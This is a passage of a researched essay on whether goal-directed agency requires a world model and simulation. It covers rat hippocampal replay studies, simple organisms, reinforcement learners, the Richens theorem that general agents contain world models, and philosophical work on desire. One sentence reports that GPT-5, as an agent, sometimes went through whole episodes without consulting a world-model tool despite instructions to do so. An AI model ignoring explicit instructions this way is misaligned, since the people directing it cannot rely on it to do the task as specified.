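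The simulations support the premise that selection can favour internal testing, but only in some environments. They may also exaggerate its advantage. The planning prey had a complete map and an accurate model of the predator's behaviour, which real animals lack. The habit-based prey it was compared with could not react to the predator after setting off. Mugan and MacIver chose this design to isolate the effect of running through a learned sequence. However, a model-free learner can learn a different response for each position of the predator and change direction as the chase develops, so some of the planning prey's advantage may have come from reacting rather than from looking ahead.

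Simulated prey that planned only on entering well-connected parts of the grid survived about as often as prey that planned all the time. Both kinds were trying to reach safety from the start. If real animals do something similar, they simulate in certain places and remain goal-directed in between.

### Sweeps at a fork in the maze

Most of the direct evidence for simulation in animals comes from the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. It contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular spot. Experimenters can record many place cells at once and estimate a rat's location from the firing alone, and sometimes the estimated location differs from where the rat actually is.

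Activity of this kind might be simulation, in which the brain uses what it knows to work out a possible course of events, or it might be recall of something that happened. Even if it is simulation, it may not affect what the rat does next. The experiments differ in how much they establish about these two questions.

In the first half of the twentieth century, the psychologists Karl Muenzinger and Tolman noticed that rats at a difficult fork often stop and look back and forth between the options. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish published recordings of place cells from rats doing this in a maze with several T-shaped junctions. *The hippocampus and exploration*, a 2012 review, reports that the position decoded from these cells usually matched the rats' real position as they ran. When the rats paused at the junction where a wrong turn carried the largest penalty, the decoded position moved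 ahead of them toward the feeders, down one arm and then the other.

These sweeps became more common early in learning, then faded once the rats could predict where their choices would lead. They did not seem to fade on a version of the task with cues, where the outcomes stayed harder to predict. Rats' pauses follow a similar pattern. According to *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* (2021), rats pause when the outcomes are close in value or the rewards have changed, and stop pausing when a simple rule will do. That paper proposes that the ability first emerged in early mammals, which fits Tomasello's dating.

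The sweeps are good evidence of simulation, because they occur when simulating would be useful to the rat and follow paths it could take. They are weaker evidence that simulation guides the choice, because they would occur at the same moments if uncertainty caused both the pause and the sweep and something else determined which way the rat went.

Damaging the hippocampus tests more directly whether it matters. In *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012) found that rats with hippocampal damage chose less accurately when they had to keep finding a reward as its location changed. Intact rats looked back and forth more before they had found the reward than afterwards, but the damaged rats did not. The hippocampus therefore contributes to choices of this kind. But it also stores the memories that any simulation would draw on, so the damaged rats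 might have done worse because they had forgotten where things were, even if no rat simulated anything.

In later recordings, the brain seems to represent possible futures much more often than rats pause to deliberate. *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* (Kay, Chung and colleagues, 2019) found activity for two upcoming maze paths alternating at 8 Hz, each path getting a cycle of about an eighth of a second. Nautilus' *In brain waves scientists see neurons juggle possible futures* explains that Johnson and Redish had connected their sweeps with deliberation but had not investigated whether left and right alternated regularly. In the new recordings, the two usually alternated, although not perfectly.

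The alternation grew stronger as the rats approached the fork but did not appear to control which way they went, according to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*. The alternation could still supply options for another part of the brain to choose among. Consistent with this, researchers who recorded from the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex at the same time found that hippocampal activity ran through the alternatives, while prefrontal activity predicted which one the rat would take. If that is right, rats have something like the division between a world model and a planner, with the two working closely together.

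### Does replay plan the next move?

Place cells also fire in sequence while a rat stands still to eat or rest. During bursts of fast electrical activity called sharp-wave ripples, they fire in the order the rat would pass their locations along a path, but many times faster than it could run. Researchers call this replay because the first examples they found repeated paths the rat had taken.

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, designed a task to test whether such sequences could also represent future paths. Four rats searched for liquid chocolate in a two-metre by two-metre arena with 36 wells. On every trial a rat first had to find chocolate in an unpredictable well and could then get more from a "home" well, which stayed the same all day and changed the next. For the first 19 trials of each day, the unpredictable well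 was always a new one, so each trip home was a combination of start and goal that the rat had not met that day. The experimenters recorded up to 250 place cells at a time.

They identified 2,028 sequences that traced a path through the arena, lasting about a tenth of a second on average and covering between 40 centimetres and two metres. When the rat was away from home, the sequences ended at the home well more often than anywhere else. The sequences matched the path the rat was about to take much better than the one it had just taken, even during the first 19 trials. They also matched its future path better than its current heading, so they weren't simply pointing wherever the rat was facing. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the sequences tended to go there too, and the home well was represented less.

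This looks like simulation, because a recording of past runs would not so readily produce the right path for a new combination of start and goal. The sequences also predict behaviour. But the rat may have already decided where to go, in which case the sequence would reflect the decision rather than help to make it. Pfeiffer and Foster suggest that a sequence might strengthen the chosen path so that the rat can follow it step by step. They also say it is unknown whether rats can use sequences to work out the best route around barriers, which would be a harder test of planning than crossing an open floor.

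Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences*, identify a weakness in designs of this kind. When rats repeatedly visit a few rewarded places, a rat's next destination is also somewhere it has been rewarded, so replay of that place could be either a plan or a memory. They built an eight-arm maze to separate the two. One arm gave large rewards until the rat had collected between 4 and 15 of them, and then the rewards moved to another arm without warning. Before each choice, the rat had to keep its nose in one of two central ports for between 2 and 20 seconds, which gave it plenty of time to plan. The experimenters could then compare the arms it replayed with the arm it chose.

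In four rats studied by Gillespie and colleagues, between 35 and 47 percent of the detected ripples represented part of the maze away from the rat, but replaying an arm made the rat neither more nor less likely to visit it next. A drop in visits would also have suggested a link, since an animal might simulate an option and decide against it. Replay favoured arms the rat had not visited recently and arms that had reliably given rewards in the past, even after the rewards had stopped. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay helps to maintain memories and does not directly guide the next choice.

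*Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, a 2023 study of four rats in a maze where one arm gave shocks, also finds that replay is unlikely to underlie route planning. Most of the replay happened at the reward site between trials, and very little happened at the choice point. One rat twice replayed a run up the shock arm and then chose the safe arm, which might have been deliberation, but two events are too few to tell.

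The case against planning is incomplete. The concern about rewarded places does not explain why Pfeiffer and Foster's sequences changed when their rats were about to go somewhere other than home. The rats in the eight-arm maze had practised extensively, and during much of the task they could succeed by returning to the arm where they had last found a reward. If simulation fades once a simple rule works, as the sweeps did, an experimenter might find little of it there. This explanation is weaker for the periods when the rats were searching for a new rewarded arm. Loren Frank, whose laboratory ran the experiment, told the Simons Foundation (2021) that his team saw no influence of replay on the next choice in these tasks. Replay might still help by updating a map that the rat uses later.

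People may use replay both to plan and to preserve memories. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful. After seeing the result, with nothing left to decide, they replayed paths they had visited less in the recent past, much as the rats did. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) had already concluded, mainly from work on rodents, that replay contributes to both memory and decision making. This seems the most likely answer, but it means that replay alone does not show that an animal is planning.

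Planning a route doesn't always depend on the hippocampus. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that animals can take new routes to a fixed goal without a working hippocampus. Pfeiffer and Foster had moved the home well every day because they thought a changing goal was more likely to involve the hippocampus.

### Calling up a distant place

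In all these experiments, the researchers waited for remote activity to happen and then tried to interpret it, so they could not tell whether the rats had any control over it. Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain–machine interface*. They used a decoder to connect rats' place cells to a virtual-reality arena, so that the place represented in a rat's hippocampus determined what happened on the screen. In one task, the rat had to move itself to a goal by representing the places it needed to reach. In another, it had to move an object to the goal and keep it there. The rats learned to do both efficiently, for arbitrary goals, through hippocampal activity alone.

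Tim Harris, one of the researchers, says in Janelia's *Rats have an imagination, new research suggests* (2023) that the "stunning thing" was how long the rats could think about one place and no other.

*Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback* reports a similar result without a virtual world. According to PsyPost's *Scientists unlock the hidden workings of memory using neurofeedback in rats*, the rats first explored a maze, then stayed near a port in its centre with the lights on the arms turned off. When a rat's hippocampus represented an arm the experimenters had chosen, a tone sounded, and the rat could collect a reward if it responded quickly. The rats could not see the target arm and had no cue to remind them of it, but over several sessions they learned to represent it more often.

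These are clear cases of what Gärdenfors calls detached representation, since nothing in the rats' surroundings prompted them to represent the target. They also show that rats can use such representations to pursue a goal, but not that rats compare the results of different actions before choosing one. The equipment turned the representation itself into an action, like pressing a lever, and rewarded it. A rat could learn to produce the rewarded pattern of activity by trial and error, as a Skinnerian creature would. That explanation is less convincing for Lai and colleagues' rats, which could reach arbitrary goals and must have used some knowledge of the arena's layout. Rats can therefore control at least one ability that simulation requires, but these experiments don't show how often they use it to make decisions.

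### Replay in sleep

Replay also occurs during sleep. The review *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* describes how place cells that fired in order while a rat ran through a maze fire again in a similar order when it sleeps. The run took seconds, but the replay takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The sleeping rat isn't acting, and its surroundings aren't driving the sequence. Whether this counts as offline simulation depends on whether the rat's brain is working anything out or only repeating what happened.

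Replay can produce sequences that the animal has never experienced, as Diekmann and Cheng (2023) point out in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*. Their model explains replay without a planner. It picks each step partly at random, favouring places the animal has experienced strongly and places similar to the last one, and avoiding those it has just replayed. If the brain works like this, replay can produce a new path without any search for one.

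*Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* (2015) makes the stronger claim that the brain constructs a path toward something the animal wants. Rats saw two arms of a maze that they could not enter, one of which had a cue to a reward. When they rested afterwards, their place cells fired in sequences that matched those in their later runs down the cued arm. The paper's reviewers were not convinced. They noted that the sequences ran backward as often as forward, while a path to the reward should mostly run forward. They also noted that other experiments had found sequences anticipating a new path without any cue or view of it. Pfeiffer (2018), in *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, lists as one possibility that replay is an incidental product of existing connections.

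Sleep replay seems to affect what animals do later. Pfeiffer and Foster cite experiments in which researchers electrically interrupted ripples during sleep, and the results suggest that those ripples play a role in learning. A simulation can influence choices long after it has ended if it changes what the animal has stored. Engineers use this method in Dyna, a type of reinforcement learning in which a system practises on imagined experience between real actions and updates the value it has given to each action. It can later look up those values and act without simulating anything. An animal that learned this way would look model-free at the moment of choice, so researchers who looked for simulation only just before a choice would miss the earlier simulation that had helped to form its habits.

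Sleep also separates simulation from choosing more clearly than any waking experiment does. If some sleep replay is simulation, then a brain can simulate a path when it has no decision to make, so running a model is not in itself a way of pursuing an outcome. But the rat still has goals when it wakes up, and these may shape what it replays. *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay* (2022) notes that rodents' replay includes places associated with unusually large rewards. Sleep replay would therefore be evidence of simulation without a current goal, but not of simulation by an animal that has no goals.

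## Whether an agent must have a world model

Rats have both goals and some of the means to simulate, so experiments on them can't show whether a creature could have goals without being able to simulate. Simpler systems, starting with single cells, are a better test. If even one of them is an agent and has no world model, agency does not require one.

### Agents without a nervous system

*Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"* (Brette, 2021) describes how *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, avoids obstacles. When it hits one, it swims backward, turns and sets off in a new direction. If it hits the obstacle again, it can repeat the routine, so it eventually gets past without having to represent where the obstacle is.

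The philosopher Tyler Burge still counts this swimming as an action. Pollon (2019) describes and criticises Burge's account of "primitive agency" in *Agency in the Natural World*. For Burge, an action is "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism" that issues from the organism's central behavioural capacities. A muscle spasm doesn't qualify because it involves only part of the body. Shivering, sneezing and a deer's freezing in the headlights involve the whole animal, but they don't qualify either, because Burge attributes them to peripheral systems. Swimming and eating do qualify, in both paramecia and fish. Burge thinks this kind of agency came before perception and other kinds of representation, which developed from it.

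Pollon objects that Burge never explains what makes a capacity central. A paramecium has no central nervous system, and on the most straightforward biological readings of "central", all behaviour counts as action, even sneezing. If Burge used mental states to draw the line, he would return to the kind of account he wanted to replace. If he relied on his examples alone, no biological finding could count against him. This objection weakens Burge's way of separating actions from other behaviour more than it weakens the claim that simple organisms act, which Pollon accepts. Pollon's own examples are the alga *Chlamydomonas* and the water flea *Daphnia*, which use several senses to swim toward whatever place best balances their competing needs. He leaves open whether they represent anything.

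Other accounts extend agency to bacteria. *E. coli* swims in straight runs and changes direction by tumbling at random. It tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising, so it drifts toward the food without any map of where the food is. Djedovic's *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation* (2020) defines natural agents as systems that adjust what they do to the opportunities around them in pursuit of their goals. It treats cognition as a special case, in which an agent can also take the world to be a certain way, rightly or wrongly. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* compares two ways of giving such agency a scientific basis, one starting from how an organism maintains itself and the other from how it deals with its surroundings.

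The best-known definition of the first kind comes from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), who set three conditions, none of which mentions a model. An agent must be an individual that distinguishes itself from its environment. Its interaction with the environment must be asymmetrical, in that the agent adjusts the interaction and isn't only acted upon. And it must make these adjustments according to some norm, so that it can succeed or fail. A bacterium plausibly meets all three conditions, since its own metabolism keeps it alive and it may starve if it swims the wrong way. A thermostat, by contrast, follows a norm set by its user and is not harmed if the room stays cold.

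### Learning from reward

Machines are a clearer test case than organisms because engineers know what they built into them. A biologist might still find something like a model inside a bacterium, but a model-free learning algorithm has no explicit one. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that some model-free systems are agents.

Butlin starts from Fred Dretske's theory that behaviour is an action if the system has learned to produce it in response to an internal state, and learned this because the state correlates with something in the environment. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition. So does AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories, since it has learned to answer "panda" in a state that correlates with pandas. But AlexNet doesn't pursue anything. In training it received the right answer after every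 image, and its answers had no effect on which image came next.

A system that learns by reinforcement does affect what it meets next, and it has to exploit this to do well. Butlin therefore adds a condition to Dretske's: the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning how far an output helps the system do well over a whole episode. One standard method, Q-learning, stores a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. After every step it moves that value in the direction of

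$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

where $R$ is the reward just received, $Q(s',a')$ is the stored value of the best action in the new state, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards.

Suppose that turning right in a maze earns 1 point and ends the episode, while turning left earns nothing but leads to a room with a lever worth 10. All values start at 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and each update changes a value by half the difference. The first press of the lever raises its stored value to 5. The next time the system turns left, it enters a state whose best action has a value of 5, so the difference is $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ and the value of turning left rises to 2.25. Turning left now has a higher value than turning right, though it has never directly earned a point and the system has no record that left leads to the lever.

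Another method, Monte Carlo control, averages the total reward that followed each action over many episodes. Butlin counts both as sufficient for agency. He excludes thermostats, which don't learn, and language models trained only to predict the next word, because in training their outputs don't affect their inputs. He also excludes a planner that gets its world model from a programmer, again because it hasn't learned. This is odd, because such a planner's choices depend on their expected outcomes as directly as any system's do. But a critic can drop the demand for learning and still accept Butlin's case that Q-learning produces agents. In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin gives models a role beyond basic agency, saying that systems that use them to search forward through possible actions are capable of something that may reasonably be called action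 for reasons.

### Whether this is only regulation

One can object that all these accounts describe regulation rather than agency. A bacterium's chemistry changes how often it tumbles, and a Q-learner updates its stored values, but neither represents an outcome and acts to reach it. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026) reports that "agency" is a hotly contested term in biology, and that some biologists reject it for every organism except humans. By contrast, *Why people are atypical agents* treats simple systems governed by feedback, such as insects, as the standard cases, and calls people agents only by extension, as one might call a country or a corporation an agent.

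Arguing over which cases are standard has no obvious end, so it is more helpful to look at what the Q-learner does. It turns left because turning left has led to reward two steps later, which is more than a thermostat does. But if someone disconnected the lever, it would keep turning left for a while even if it had seen the cut wire, like the model-free learner that kept taking the bridge. Only past outcomes shape its outputs, so it is goal-directed only to a low degree. Anyone who wants to require a world model for agency can reserve the word "agent" for systems with higher degrees of goal-directedness, but then the claim that agents need world models is true mainly because of how they define the word.

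A better question about necessity is how much a system can achieve without a model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without explicit representations of it. People have often cited against this view Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. A regulator that does the same thing in every state also meets this condition.

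### The theorem that general agents contain world models

Richens and colleagues prove a result that supports the necessity reading far better, though only for agents that can pursue many goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and no reward. The agent sees the state fully, the transition probabilities never change, and any state can be reached from any other. The agent receives its goals from outside, as instructions.

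The simplest goal is to reach some state now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal lists several subgoals in order, and the number of subgoals is its depth, $n$. A goal may also offer alternatives. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and raise the alarm. An agent is a policy that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action.

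The theorem allows for an imperfect agent, whose failure rate, $\delta$, is measured against the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. If the best possible agent would succeed with probability 0.8 and $\delta$ is 0.25, the agent must succeed with probability at least 0.6. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's internal workings or training.

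The proof gives a procedure for recovering the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. It works rather like finding out what a gambler believes by offering bets. Take the traveller who can reach the market by the bridge or by the road, and suppose that each trip by the bridge gets him there on time with probability 0.75, independently of the others. An experimenter who doesn't know this number gives him a goal with two alternatives:

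- Go by the bridge today. Then, in ten further trips by the bridge, arrive on time at most seven times.
- Go by the road today. Then, in ten further trips by the bridge, arrive on time more than seven times.

Today's trip doesn't count toward the total and only reveals which alternative the traveller has chosen. He can't influence how the ten trips turn out, so he should pick the more likely alternative. The chance of more than seven successes is 0.526 and the chance of at most seven is 0.474, so he takes the road. When the experimenter raises the dividing line from seven to eight, the chance of at most eight successes is 0.756, so the traveller switches to the bridge. Because he switches at eight, the procedure estimates the probability as $(8 - \tfrac{1}{2})/10 = 0.75$.

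The experimenter only needs to see which route the traveller chooses on the first day, without watching the ten trips or having access to the traveller's thoughts. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function.

A less competent traveller's choices give a less exact estimate. With $\delta = 0.2$, he may choose an alternative whose chance is only 80 percent of the better one's. When the line is at seven, the two chances are so close that he may wrongly take the bridge, which would make the estimate 0.65. When the line is at six or eight, the chances are too far apart for him to make that mistake.

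In general the error in the recovered probability $\hat{P}$ satisfies

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Ten trips make a goal of depth 21, with two subgoals per trip and one for the opening move. For $P = 0.75$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the bound is then about 0.15. With a thousand trips it falls to 0.015. If an agent succeeded only a tenth as often as the best one on goals of a thousand trips, it would still reveal the probability to within about 0.04. So an agent can be unreliable and still have to know a good deal about its environment if its goals are long enough.

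Rare events are an exception. If an event happens once in a thousand attempts, the bound for a thousand trips is slightly larger than the event's probability, so a competent agent may know nothing about the event.

### Agents with only immediate goals

For a goal of depth 1, the bound divides by zero and guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues prove separately that agents concerned only with the next step need not have a world model, so this is not just a weakness of the first proof. Such an agent has to know which action is best, but not how good it is. If a traveller who cares only about arriving on time today chooses perfectly and takes the bridge, we can infer that the bridge is at least as good as the road. But both routes might always get him there on time, or neither ever might, so his choice is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1 that the bridge will.

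The simple agents described above may therefore not need a world model. A bacterium that responds to rising concentrations may have no goals beyond the next step, and Tomasello's first vertebrates, which could only go ahead with an action or hold back, may have had few. The Q-learner in the maze looks beyond the next step in the sense that later rewards shape its values, but it has one fixed goal, and the theorem applies only to agents that can switch among many.

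A rough count shows why the number of goals matters. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a fixed policy for a single goal is a list of 20 choices, which can carry at most $20 \log_2 5$, or about 46, bits of information. But there are 100 state-action pairs, each with its own set of probabilities for the next state, and 46 bits are too few to encode them all with useful accuracy.

### The experiment

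Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment of this size, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and queried them with goals of depth up to 600. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Maximum depth of goals | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
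|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Both experience and depth helped, although going beyond depth 50 made little difference, presumably because the agents' knowledge had become the limit. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate probabilities, because accuracy depended in practice on the agents' average performance.

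The experiment is limited as evidence that an agent must have a world model, because the agents it tested were model-based. Each learned an explicit model and used it to decide what to do. The procedure used only their choices, so this was a fair test of whether it could recover a model already known to exist. The experiment does not show that the procedure would find a model in an agent trained without an explicit one. The argument for that rests on the proof.

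### The forerunner and the follow-ups

In a related theorem from 2024, Richens and Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Suppose that the river by the market road and a warning flag on its bank always rise together. A traveller with many different errands only needs to know how likely the two are to be up tomorrow. If someone starts raising the flag at random, the traveller also needs to know that the rising river causes the flag to go up, and not the reverse. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

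Work in 2026 has extended the later theorem and also narrowed what one should expect from it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) proves versions for agents that see only part of their environment, agents that choose partly at random, and agents less general than the original theorem required. The first extension matters because no animal sees everything relevant to its choices. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) also derives what an agent must contain from how well it performs under uncertainty.

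*World Models in Pieces* (2026) criticises the requirement that an agent be competent at every goal. Because the failure rate is a worst-case figure, a few hard goals can make the guarantee uninformative for all the others, as happened with the agents in the experiment. The original proof needs only a small set of goals for each transition, which weakens the objection. *World Models in Pieces* also shows that good performance on a small, checkable set of goals is enough to certify part of the model. Outside that part, behaviour constrains the model less, and attempts to recover it may give wrong answers. On this account, an agent in a very large world needs accurate knowledge only of the transitions that matter to its goals. This seems to describe animals, and probably most AI systems, more realistically than a model with the same accuracy everywhere.

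It also makes the connection between agency and modelling look more gradual. The bound shrinks smoothly as goals get longer and failures become rarer. The only sharp change is between agents with purely immediate goals and the rest, though an agent with very short goals still needs to know very little.

Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could also help explain how animals came to have world models. An animal that had to succeed at many simple tasks without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure would kill it, would need a world model even without a complicated society or an uncertain food supply. This strengthens the argument that dangerous mistakes favour internal models, but it does not establish whether any particular ancestor faced a wide enough range of tasks.

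### Containing a model and simulating with it

The theorem is less helpful for the threshold claim, which is about simulation. Richens and colleagues state that it proves the agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses that model in any specific way, such as for planning. An experimenter can extract the model from the agent's choices even if the agent never runs it.

An agent could in principle answer the procedure's questions from a lookup table. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, so ten questions about each would take 20,000 entries. Directions from each state to every other would add a few hundred more. Someone could reconstruct the transition probabilities by querying this table, but the table would only match questions to answers. If an engineer calculated those answers, any simulation happened before the agent existed.

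An agent that can handle every goal of a given depth can't rely on a table of answers, because there are far too many goals. It has to work some answers out, but it need not simulate to do so. The traveller could multiply 0.75 by ten and compare the result, 7.5, with the dividing line. He would be using what he knows about the bridge without imagining any trips across it.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* follows Craik in treating a world model as something an agent runs before acting. In the theorem, the term means only a close enough approximation to the transition probabilities. Confusing the two senses makes it easy to misread the theorem, which is about information, as a claim that agents imagine outcomes before they act.

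*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as showing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents, which is right if "general" is used in its technical sense. The paper then trains a language model to simulate the environments in which other language-model agents work. Building a separate simulator makes more sense if some capable agents cannot run the model implicit in their policy.

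An agent with access to a simulator won't necessarily use it well either. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gave agents built on vision-language models a world model that they could consult before acting. The agents generally did worse when forced to use it than when its use was optional. GPT-5 sometimes went through a whole episode without consulting it, despite instructions to do so before each action. The world models were separate tools, not parts of the agents, and AI systems have improved since. But the study shows that an agent can have a source of predictions without being able to plan with it.

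To find out whether a system simulates, researchers therefore have to look inside it, as they did with rats' place cells. Some have done so with neural networks that learned to plan without being given a model.

### From agents to models, but not back

According to the theorem, any agent that pursues goals competently must contain a world model. This does not imply that anything containing a world model pursues goals.

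Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older methods. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives an agent's goal from a world model and the agent's policy, although it may need to observe the agent in several environments to determine the goal. The new procedure derives the world model from a policy and its goals. Each method needs two of the three to find the third, so a world model by itself yields neither a goal nor a policy, as the two planners in the bridge example showed.

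## Whether a system could model the world and want nothing

The forecaster in the bridge example models the river, simulates the traveller's trip and pursues no goal. A critic can reply that this description assumes such a system is possible, which is what it is supposed to show. Perhaps nothing could understand a river without wanting something, just as nothing can have a shape without having a size. If so, the sufficiency reading of the threshold claim would be a conceptual truth, and the forecaster would be impossible. To test this, one can ask whether there could be a pure knower, a being with beliefs but no desires.

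### Direction of fit

Philosophers often contrast beliefs and desires by their direction of fit. If a traveller believes that a bridge is open when it is closed, he should change his belief. If he wants the bridge to be open, its being closed is no reason to stop wanting that, and it is the bridge that should change, if anything. Philosophers therefore say that beliefs have a mind-to-world direction of fit and desires have a world-to-mind one, standard terms that Lauria and Deonna explain in *Introduction* (2017), the opening chapter of their book *The Nature of Desire*.

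This contrast supports an argument in the tradition of David Hume. Beliefs and desires are different kinds of state because they have opposite directions of fit. No belief about how things are entails a desire about how they should be, so a being could have beliefs and no desires.

The last step does not follow. Someone who believes that the river is rising may want it to rise, want it to fall or not care, and the same goes for any other belief. This shows that a believer can lack any particular desire, but not that a believer can lack all desires at once. Similarly, a wall need not be any particular colour, but every wall has some colour. The Humean argument therefore makes a pure knower plausible without proving that one is possible, and an opponent can still look for a reason why beliefs must come with some desire.

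Some philosophers also reject the first step. Gregory, in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, argues that desires are such beliefs. On his view, to want coffee is to believe that one has a reason to drink it, and this belief has both directions of fit. *Pleasure and Desire*, a philosophy blog post, argues that desires, like beliefs, can be correct or incorrect because they represent how good or bad the options are for the animal. It assigns the world-to-mind direction to intentions and automatic urges to move.

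If Gregory is right, some knowledge brings desire with it, but only knowledge about one's own reasons. A forecaster with beliefs only about rivers and bridges would still want nothing, and so would one that correctly believed it had no reasons to do anything. David Lewis raised a technical difficulty for views of this kind. He argued that if rational people are motivated to bring something about exactly to the extent that they believe it good, inconsistencies follow within a familiar form of decision theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), others have tried to save the idea by formulating it differently.

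### The Weather Watchers

The best-known thought experiment in this area is the Weather Watchers, from Galen Strawson's book *Mental Reality* (1994). The Weather Watchers are intelligent, sentient creatures rooted to the ground and "profoundly interested in the local weather" (quoted in the blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19*, 2018). They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, and they understand that they live in an objective, spatial world. But they are physically incapable of any behaviour and have no disposition to behave.

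Strawson argues against the most widely held theory of desire, which says that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. His imagined Weather Watcher may long for sunshine all week and be delighted when it comes, without being disposed to do anything. If this is coherent, a desire is not the same as a disposition to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that some people with neurological injuries might be real cases.

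Strawson's Weather Watchers observe everything and do nothing, but they are not pure knowers, because they have desires as well as beliefs and care a great deal about the weather. The case separates desire from the disposition to act, but not from belief. If it bears on predictors at all, it is a reason for caution, since a system that cannot act might still have wants.

It is also unclear whether Strawson would apply the case to machines. He connects desire closely with pleasure and displeasure, and in *'Mental'*, another chapter of the same book, he defines mental properties so that only beings with experiences can have them. He imagines a machine with a round hole and a square hole, which sorts shapes by letting each fall through the hole that fits. People can sort shapes too, but he does not count the machine's ability as mental, and he says the same of much more sophisticated machines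 that lack experience. He admits that he is "expounding an intuition, not offering an argument". By his definition, an unconscious forecaster would have neither beliefs nor desires, so it would trivially want nothing. One can still ask whether it has a world model and whether its outputs depend on the effects they would have, since neither notion is defined in terms of experience.

### Removing the caring

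Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees with Strawson that wanting is not a disposition to act, but sees no more reason to define it by pleasure. A man may take cold showers for his health and get no pleasure from them. A cleaner who knocks at an office door and is asked "What do you want?" can truthfully answer "To empty your rubbish bin" without looking forward to it. Following Anthony Kenny, Roughley proposes that wanting something means having an attitude one could express as "Let it be the case that...", which amounts to setting a standard for the world.

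He then imagines Disaffected Weather Watchers, who can no longer feel pleasure or displeasure. They still set standards for the weather and notice whether it meets them. On Roughley's account they still want things, so they are not pure knowers either.

The creatures would be pure knowers only if their standards were removed too. They would still see the clouds, remember last week's storm and expect rain by evening. They could work out what would follow if the wind changed. They would have no hopes, fears or disappointments, since those depend on caring how things turn out. They also could not be interested in the weather, because being interested partly consists in wanting to know. Their beliefs would have to form without interest, as when someone hears a noise without listening for it.

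There is no obvious contradiction in a sentient forecaster that wants nothing. Roughley says something close to this when he considers which capacities a wanter can lose. He holds that wanting depends on believing, because nobody can set a standard for the world without some idea of what it is for things to be one way or another. He says the reverse, that believing depends on wanting, is "arguably not the case", but he doesn't argue for this. The absence of an obvious contradiction also doesn't prove that there is none.

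### The reply that wanting requires acting

The philosophers Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker deny that the Weather Watchers have desires. *On Desire 2018. Part 18* (2018) sets out their view that anyone who desires something is disposed to act in whatever ways they think will help bring it about. The next post in the series adds that there must be at least one kind of action the person does not regard as useless for that purpose, and that the person must not think the desired thing is already the case. On this view, attitudes toward what one cannot change are wishes, so someone may wish that Mozart had lived longer but cannot desire it.

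The blogger Alonzo Fyfe objects that desires would then come and go too easily. A person who wants something, gets it, loses it and starts pursuing it again would have no desire in between. Fyfe compares this to thinking that a magnetic field disappears whenever nobody has a compass. In *On Desire 2018. Part 20* (2018), he concedes that the dispute may be partly about how to use a word, like the dispute over whether Pluto is a planet.

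Neither view supports the sufficiency reading. If Strawson is right, the Weather Watchers have desires, but the story stipulates those desires along with their beliefs. If Döring and Eker are right, the Weather Watchers have beliefs and no desires, which makes them pure knowers in a strict sense, though they still have wishes. A theory that ties wanting to action makes it easier to defend the claim that a system that only models the world could want nothing.

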